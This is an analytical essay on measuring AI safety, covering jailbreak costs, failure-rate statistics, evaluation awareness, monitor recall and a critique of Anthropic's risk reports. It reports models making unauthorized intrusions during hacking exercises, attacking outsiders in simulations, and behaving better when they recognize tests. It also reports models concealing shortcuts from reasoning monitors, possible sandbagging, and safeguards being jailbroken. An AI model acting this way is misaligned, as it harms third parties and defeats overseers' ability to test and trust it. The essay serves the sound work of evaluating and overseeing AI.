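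More recent models have a similar record. SecurityWeek reported that a bounty program of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. By June 12, Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes this as a minor jailbreak, because weaker models could do the same things, and says nobody had yet found a universal one. Anthropic also considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and presents its classifiers as a way to make successful attacks take more effort.

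Government testers have had more success than most bounty hunters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its researchers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that the time experts needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

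These results show that the tested systems can be jailbroken, and they strongly suggest that some have become harder to jailbreak. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for a novice, but an expert could finish in less than a working day and might then share the result.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how much it would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the group's automated tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It calls this a floor, "not a clean bill of health," because it held some attacks back and a skilled attacker could do better. An attacker can also pick the least secure model that is capable enough, so a company that makes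 its own model 200 times as expensive to break may mostly send attackers to other models. That still helps if those models are less capable, or if their developers catch up.

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what else the attacker could use. In a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The levels run from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, but doesn't say how often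 each level may occur.

Aviation regulators do set such limits. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists the probabilities behind the European regulator's terms. The table matches each probability to the kind of failure it limits, and adds the number of failure-free test hours needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the limit is met.

| Kind of failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
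|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A catastrophic failure is one that would typically destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at the limit of one in a billion. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one in 10 million. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

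The limit therefore applies to one kind of failure during one hour of flight. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, the overall target still allows up to five accidents a year from system failures. If the one-in-a-billion limit applied to each chatbot query instead, a service with a billion queries a day could fail about once a day.

Engineers calculate an airliner's probability of failure instead of testing it for three billion hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft more than 340 years of continuous flight. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on system safety from the FAA, the American regulator, has a section on how to do this. If three pumps fail independently, each in one hour out of 1,000, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. This works for pumps because engineers can measure how often they wear out, but software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake is present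 in every copy from the start.

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't fill this gap for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, found that every statistical way of establishing such low failure rates required an impractical amount of testing. Even 10,000 copies running at once would need 34 years, because the total hours of testing stay the same. Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. If two versions failed independently, each in one hour out of 100,000, they would fail together in one hour out of 10 billion. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can show such independence without testing for joint failures, which takes as long as the original test. In experiments, separately written programs had often failed on the same inputs.

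Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a long period without failures. If that person started out considering all failure rates equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for ten years without a failure has a 50 percent chance of running another ten without one. For that chance to be 99 percent, it would need to have run for 990 years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining test results with evidence from good engineering practice and the software's design would help, but not enough to show failure rates as low as one in a billion hours.

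Airliners have relied on flight-control software since the 1980s, and their very good safety record is now strong evidence that the software is safe. But that evidence came from flights with passengers on board. Regulators had to approve the software before they had this evidence, mainly by checking how the developers had written and reviewed the code.

### Evidence from the road

Operating experience can settle a question of safety, as driving shows. Accidents on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organization, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

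Injuries are much easier to study. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough. Real cars do have injury crashes, so the distance needed is longer, but companies can still drive it.

In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human crash rates in the same cities. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study provides much less evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance at the rate RAND used.

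This evidence supports a reduction claim, which is what the public needed to know about a replacement for human drivers. The company could support this claim because human drivers provided a standard for comparison, lesser crashes were common enough to count, and few people were trying to make the cars crash. It could also collect the evidence on public roads, because no single crash could kill more than a small number of people.

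Many AI failures can be corrected. If a company's agent issues an unauthorized refund, the mistake costs money, but the company can usually correct it and learn from it. The company can start by using the agent with a few customers, compare the agent's unauthorized payments with those of human staff, and expand if the agent does better.

The worst harms, such as a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, are more like the loss of an airliner, and in some ways harder to assess. People would not accept any human failure rate as a standard. Nobody can wait for several pandemics to estimate how often they occur. Attackers will look for the rare input that works, and developers replace their models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning implies that a year without a catastrophe would, on that evidence alone, give only a 50% chance of another such year, even if neither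 the model nor its users changed.

Developers could use lesser failures to estimate the rate of catastrophes, much as injuries can be used to estimate deaths on the road. RAND's figures imply about 70 reported injuries for every death, and decades of crash records make that ratio fairly reliable. Developers can count jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions, but nobody knows how many it would take to produce one catastrophe. The ratio may be very large, because the attacker would still need materials, skill and luck, but it could shrink quickly as models get better at helping with the remaining steps.

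A developer who wants to claim that such a catastrophe is very unlikely therefore has to rely partly on barriers, as aircraft designers do. Anthropic, for example, offers the less restricted version of Fable 5 only to selected organizations and protects the public version with several layers of safeguards. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence applies to these layers too, especially since an attacker will look for inputs that get past all of them at once. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate filters made more similar mistakes than a separate filter and one that used the model's internal activity did. Combining the two kinds stopped more attacks, but their mistakes were still correlated.

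## Does good behavior in tests carry over to deployment?

A failure rate from a test applies only to the kinds of inputs tested. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on three million conversations in English and sees no failures. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate in such conversations is at most one in a million. But if 2 percent of conversations after release are in Welsh, and the chatbot fails in all of them, a service with a million conversations a day would have 20,000 failures a day that the test could not have detected.

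Finding no failures on one source of inputs implies nothing about another unless the developer adds an assumption that links the two. For example, a chatbot that fails only in Welsh behaves the same in English as one that never fails, so more testing in English wouldn't distinguish them.

Developers do overlook whole kinds of situations. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Its staff had never tested the models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits.

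### How different use can be from testing

One linking assumption is that no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing. Write T(x) for the probability of input x in testing and U(x) for its probability in use. The assumption is then that U(x) ≤ w · T(x) for every x. If the system fails on input x with the same probability p(x) in both settings,

rate in use = Σ U(x) p(x) ≤ w · Σ T(x) p(x) = w · (rate in testing).

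A test of 520 prompts with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the failure rate. If w is 50, the limit for real use is about 29 percent. To lower that limit to 0.57 percent, the developer would need to run 26,000 prompts, 50 times as many, without a failure.

The factor of 50 can be exactly right. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 0.5 percent of the test and 25 percent of real use. If the chatbot fails on all of them and on nothing else, its failure rate is 0.5 percent in testing and 25 percent in use.

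A developer who claims that retraining has lowered the failure rate in use also needs the reverse assumption, that no input is more than v times as common in testing as in use. The old version's failure rate in use is then at least its tested rate divided by v. Together, the two assumptions guarantee an improvement in use only if the tested rate fell by a factor of more than v · w. If v and w are both 5, the tested rate must fall by a factor of more than 25, so a tenfold drop is not enough.

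Some inputs may never appear in the test at all, and then no value of w is large enough. If such inputs make up a share s of real use, the limit becomes

w · (rate in testing) + s,

because the system might fail on every one of them. If an agent meets an untested kind of task once in every 1,000 tasks, no amount of testing on the other kinds can bring the limit below 0.1 percent.

Attackers can make w very large by repeating any input that works. If such an input appears once in a million test prompts and an attacker sends only that input, w is a million, and the formula does not rule out the system failing every time, even after three million clean trials.

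To find w, the developer has to compare the test prompts with records of real use, because counting failures can't reveal it. A new product has no such records yet. People also rarely send exactly the same prompt twice, so the developer has to sort prompts into kinds and assume that the system fails equally often on test prompts and real prompts of the same kind. That is a strong assumption, because Angell and colleagues saw rewording change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and Kaur found benchmark prompts much more similar to one another than to real queries.

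### When a model recognizes the test

The formula also requires p(x) to be the same in testing and in use. Evaluation awareness can break that condition. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term for models that recognize an evaluation and change their behavior as a result. Another way to describe the problem is to count signs of a test, such as an implausible company name, as part of the input. If every test contains such a sign and real use never does, the inputs that occur in real use have zero probability in testing, and no finite w can relate their probabilities in use to those in testing.

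When Anthropic's researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its part in one of the four incidents, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

A test that a model only sometimes recognizes still provides some information. Suppose the model recognizes the test in a share a of trials and never fails in those, while in the rest it behaves as it would in use. Its failure rate in use is then

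(rate in testing) / (1 − a).

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests. If a is 0.29, the rate in use is only about 1.4 times the tested rate. But the formula assumes that the model is equally likely to recognize every scenario, and this awareness rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. A model that recognized exactly the tests it would otherwise fail could pass every test and still fail often in use.

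Models may also recognize tests more often than their written reasoning suggests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it acknowledged that the model's evaluation awareness was significant and not always put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, a concern that METR, which evaluates AI models, had raised about its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

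Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. UK AISI extended Petri, an open-source testing tool, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often in this simulation than in Petri itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in the role of a research assistant at an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real deployment, which readers need to know to judge how much a finding of no sabotage shows.

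Making tests realistic doesn't help reveal every hidden failure, because a model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase, will pass any test that lacks the trigger.

### Two explanations for one improvement

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, AI agents acted without authorization against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

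In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common this behavior was. They counted the runs in which a model tried to attack outsiders, and read the models' reasoning to see why they made no attempt in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
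|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

In Anthropic's own behavioral tests before release, Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. But in these exercises, Mythos 5 attempted an attack more than seven times as often, though Opus 4.8 often hit a length limit and might have attempted more attacks in longer runs.

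The two models also scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack on outsiders. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, and usually stopped because something blocked it, so it might well attack where there are fewer obstacles.

Anthropic's newer models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but the two organizations explain the improvement differently. Anthropic points to training. In September, it reported that its newer models were less prone to biased reasoning, in which a model twists the evidence to justify carrying on with a task. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and suggested that this might explain some of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the company's view in October similarly.

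Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' results to better alignment, because these models were also much more likely to recognize that the exercises tested their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. A model may therefore be able to recognize tests much more often than it mentions them.

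Suppose training changed nothing, so that Mythos 5.1 would still attack in 60 percent of the runs it didn't recognize as a test. To bring its overall rate down to 0.3 percent, it would have to recognize 99.5 percent of the runs and behave well in all of them. If it recognized only 90 percent and behaved well in those, an overall rate of 0.3 percent would mean that it attacked in 3 percent of the rest, a twentieth of Mythos 5's rate. Evaluation awareness can therefore explain the whole improvement only if the model recognized nearly every test, or if its awareness was concentrated in the runs where it would otherwise have attacked. Both are possible, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

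The newer models look worse in other tests. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. That is a reduction of less than threefold, compared with 60-fold and 200-fold in the exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. The two tests count different actions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the result of either test would have been a very poor predictor of the other.

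Järviniemi and colleagues also took the record of the July incident, stopped it just before the attack, and had various models continue from there, with a program simulating the responses to their actions. They edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had rates of 1 percent or less in the 100 exercises, all frequently attacked. We should expect a high rate when a model takes over at the moment of attack, but whatever made these models behave well in the new exercises did not reliably stop them here. Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

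This experiment also casts doubt on tests that consist of questions, because Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about harm despite its behavior. As the researchers added evidence that an attack would harm a real person, the model increasingly acknowledged this when asked directly. With 16 such edits, it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when they added an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

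Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may attack targets it believes are imaginary when it would leave real people alone. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent figure hard to interpret. Anthropic is cautious about its own 30 percent figure for the same reason, since its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But in the real incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated the same thing when it was false. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has noticed the simulation.

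Anthropic changed the training and measured a difference, which is evidence that training has some real effect. But it measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and a model might recognize this test too. The results don't yet show that the newer models would attack outsiders only a hundredth as often in real use.

### Fewer visible failures

A lower count can also mean that failures have become harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that during one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

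A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have gone from missing about one shortcut in nine to missing more than one in three. If the model had taken as many shortcuts as before, the monitor's count would still have fallen by 28 percent, and the developer might have reported an improvement.

Training can penalize only what the scorer sees, so the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not deliberately penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

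A scoring model that detects only half of all failures doubles the upper limit, and the same reasoning applies to any detector. If a detector catches a fraction c of failures, a figure known as its recall, and raises no false alarms, a clean result limits c · r instead of the failure rate r. After n independent trials with no reported failures, the 95 percent limit on r is about

3 / (c · n).

If a detector catches only a fraction c of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1/c times as high. For example, if a detector with a recall of 10 percent finds no failures in three million conversations, the limit is ten failures per million instead of one. This factor multiplies w, the correction for a different mix of inputs. For the test of 520 prompts, if w is 50 and recall is one half, the limit for real use is 57 percent.

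### Watching systems in use

People who favor measurement can reply that developers don't have to rely on tests alone, because they can also watch the system in use. Records of real use contain the right mix of inputs by definition, so w is 1 as long as that mix doesn't change. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will also start to fail in real use, where the developer can count the failures. Williams and colleagues, for example, found far more calculator hacking in ChatGPT conversations than they had forecast before release.

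This reply is strong for failures that are common, visible and not too harmful. For other failures, its strength depends on what the search can detect. Anthropic's experience shows this, although the records it searched came from testing and training rather than from customers.

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

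The company then ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first search failed because it left out transcripts that contained incidents. The wider search largely fixed this, at least for the records it included. The remaining problem is the detector's recall, the share of incidents it finds in the transcripts it checks.

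If those records contained m more incidents and the search caught each one independently with probability c, it would miss all of them with probability (1 − c)ᵐ. The table shows how large m must be for this probability to fall below 5 percent.

| Recall of the search | Number of hidden incidents it would rule out |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |

The wider search found all four known incidents, which provides a rough check on its recall. If those four were a random sample, this would show with 95 percent confidence that the search caught at least 47 percent of all incidents. But they were not a random sample, since Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, and unfamiliar kinds of incidents might be harder to detect.

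A monitor's recall can be zero for one kind of failure and high for others. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior. The filters that block dangerous actions in products such as its programming agent would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. That monitor relied on the model's written claim that its environment was simulated, and concluded that no real harm was taking place.

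Some monitors don't rely on what the model says about its own behavior. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's security team discovered the July incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Such monitoring works for actions that cause unusual network traffic, but it would miss a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, because that produces the same kind of traffic as giving the right one.

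A developer can estimate a monitor's recall by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the monitor finds. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted failures resemble real ones, and the estimate may not hold for the next model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a new model fails as often as the last one but the monitor's recall falls from 90 to 45 percent, the developer will count half as many failures.

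## What can deployers truthfully claim?

A deployer can publish true statements even if its tests differ from real use and its monitors miss some failures, as long as it promises no more than the evidence supports. Suppose a bank wants customers to pay bills through an AI agent, and X is a payment the customer did not approve. The table lists seven statements the bank might publish.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs | Scope | When it expires |
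|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is safe" | judgment | a list of harms, evidence about each, and a standard for acceptable risk | one stated use | the use changes, or a new kind of harm appears |
| "It does not do X" | absence | a proof, or a barrier that stops X | every input | X happens once |
| "We found no instance of X" | report of a search | the number of records searched and the search's recall | the records searched | someone finds an instance |
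| "X fell by 90%" | reduction | failure counts for both versions, with the same inputs and scorer | those inputs and versions | the model or the mix of inputs changes |
| "X occurs in at most 1 in N requests like these, with 95% confidence" | bound | about 3N independent trials without a failure, or more trials with a few | requests from the same mix | the model or the mix of requests changes |
| "X cannot occur if these assumptions hold" | absence, with conditions | a checked proof, and reasons to believe the assumptions | every case the assumptions allow | an assumption fails |
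| "The risk is low" | judgment | estimates of how likely and how severe the harms are, and a definition of "low" | stated harms, systems and dates | the system gains abilities or access, or new evidence appears |

A customer who reads "It is safe" will probably assume it covers every kind of harm. If the bank has checked only for unapproved payments, it has no basis for implying that the agent won't reveal an account balance to a stranger. The bank would do better to publish the list of harms it considered and how much of each it decided to accept.

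A bank can truthfully claim that its AI agent does not make unapproved payments if a separate program blocks every such payment. If the developer only trained the agent not to make them, the bank should say that instead.

### Counts and conditions

"We found no instance of X" is easier to support, but readers can mistake it for a claim of absence. After Anthropic disclosed the first three of the break-ins described earlier, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. A yes would have been false, because there had been a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's later, much wider search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity." This more careful wording leaves open whether there were milder ones.

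Deployers also need evidence for their explanations of failures. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that connected its models to the internet. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic later walked the statement back, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

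A claim like "X fell by 90%" can be very imprecise when failures are few. Suppose the old agent made ten unapproved payments in 1,000 test tasks and the new one made one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 30 percent to more than 99 percent. If the old agent had made 1,000 unapproved payments and the new one 100, in two tests of equal size, the interval would be about 88 to 92 percent. The bank should therefore publish the counts along with the percentage.

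To make a bound claim, the bank has to explain what "requests like these" means. In the UK AISI test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the failure rate in such runs is at most about 34 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But Anthropic notes that the test allowed internet access and turned off the cybersecurity safeguards on its generally released models. This bound therefore applies to hacking exercises under those conditions and is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see.

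If a deployer claims that "X cannot occur if these assumptions hold", someone has to keep checking the assumptions. The bank's proof might assume that every payment goes through the payment program, which would stop being true if a programmer added another way to pay. In a similar lapse, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, a claim that the filters checked every chat would have been false, even if they worked perfectly on the chats they did check.

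### A risk report as a safety case

The claim that "the risk is low" rests on several kinds of evidence, and readers need to know how they fit together. Engineers often show this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Critics can then dispute a single claim and see which others depend on it.

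Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which is close to a safety case, as practice for a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy. Once its models passed a certain level of capability, the company would have to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Bowman and colleagues preferred the term "risk report" because they were estimating the existing risk and did not claim to have met a level fixed in advance. The distinction matters to a regulator because a good risk report can describe a high risk, whereas a safety case has to show that a standard has been met.

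Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is longer and more formal, and covers the models the company had by July 15, including one called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

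The argument considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit, or copying itself to outside computers. It divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind,

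risk = (chance that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents).

Anthropic rates some of these factors in numbered claims, shown here in shortened form.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | expected harm is low (Claim 2) | likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
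| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | expected harm is low (Claim 4) | likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low.

Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities." A model with such capabilities could plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence that Anthropic's oversight would catch. If Claim 1 is true, the fact that Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. Otherwise it is weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail.

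The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly on tests of hidden reasoning, of leaving things out of their written reasoning, and of disguising their actions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognize these tests and do badly on purpose.

He disagrees with Claim 6. If a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, Anthropic's methods would already have failed to detect it, so there would be little reason to expect the company to prevent the harm. The objection is persuasive because the formula multiplies three factors, and the third has to be estimated on the assumption that the misalignment exists. Safeguards that work well against a typical model may work badly against one that has already deceived its testers.

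A similar problem affects part of Claim 5. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause most kinds of catastrophe, that monitors would cover many of them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond in time. If a model makes ten attempts and monitors have an independent 25 percent chance of catching each one, they miss all ten only about 6 percent of the time. But a blind spot that hides one attempt may also hide the other nine. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins during its hacking exercises until events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look.

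Anthropic concludes that its claims imply a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating even if the argument hasn't changed. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 100,000 if the argument is correct, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in 100,000, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the possible mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about calculations that a physics experiment would not destroy the Earth. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of Anthropic's claims, also thinks "low" is the right rating.

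### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting its grounds

In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

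This is consistent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a product is small if any one of its factors is small. A reviewer who thinks a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe can accept a low rating without believing the model is aligned or that anyone would stop it.

The grounds for a risk estimate still matter, because they determine how long the estimate holds. Suppose two reviewers both put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at one in 1,000. One thinks the model has a 1 percent chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The other puts these chances at 50 percent and 0.2 percent. The developer then trains a new model in the same way, but this one would certainly succeed if it were misaligned. The first reviewer's estimate rises to 1 percent and the second's to 50 percent.

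METR's reason for agreeing should therefore stop applying as models improve, and it may be hard to tell when. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities." A deployer who says the risk is low because a system is weak needs tests that would show when the system is no longer weak.

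METR had drawn a similar distinction before. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

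The counting mistake is small, but it treats missing evidence as evidence of absence. A survey summary should report how many people said no and how many didn't answer.

A model can pose little risk even after crossing an early warning threshold, because such a threshold is supposed to come well before serious danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company that reports only that the risk is low leaves out that its models may have crossed the threshold.

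Deployers can specify in a safety case which models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued its assessment also applied to future models, within a specified scope. This is better than leaving readers to guess which models an old report covers, as long as someone checks each new model against the scope.

The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers could see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic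 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. The public therefore can't check most of the grounds for METR's published conclusion. A deployer who cites a review like this should mention what the reviewers could not publish.

### Words or numbers

When Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low," readers learned that the estimated risk had risen, but not whether it had doubled or increased a hundredfold. People also understand such words differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility." When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

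Stating likelihoods in words also makes it hard to check how claims combine. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four smaller claims. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each suggest that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely." Experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behavior suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely," as does a review of how Anthropic trained the current models. Anthropic argues that together these claims make it "very unlikely."

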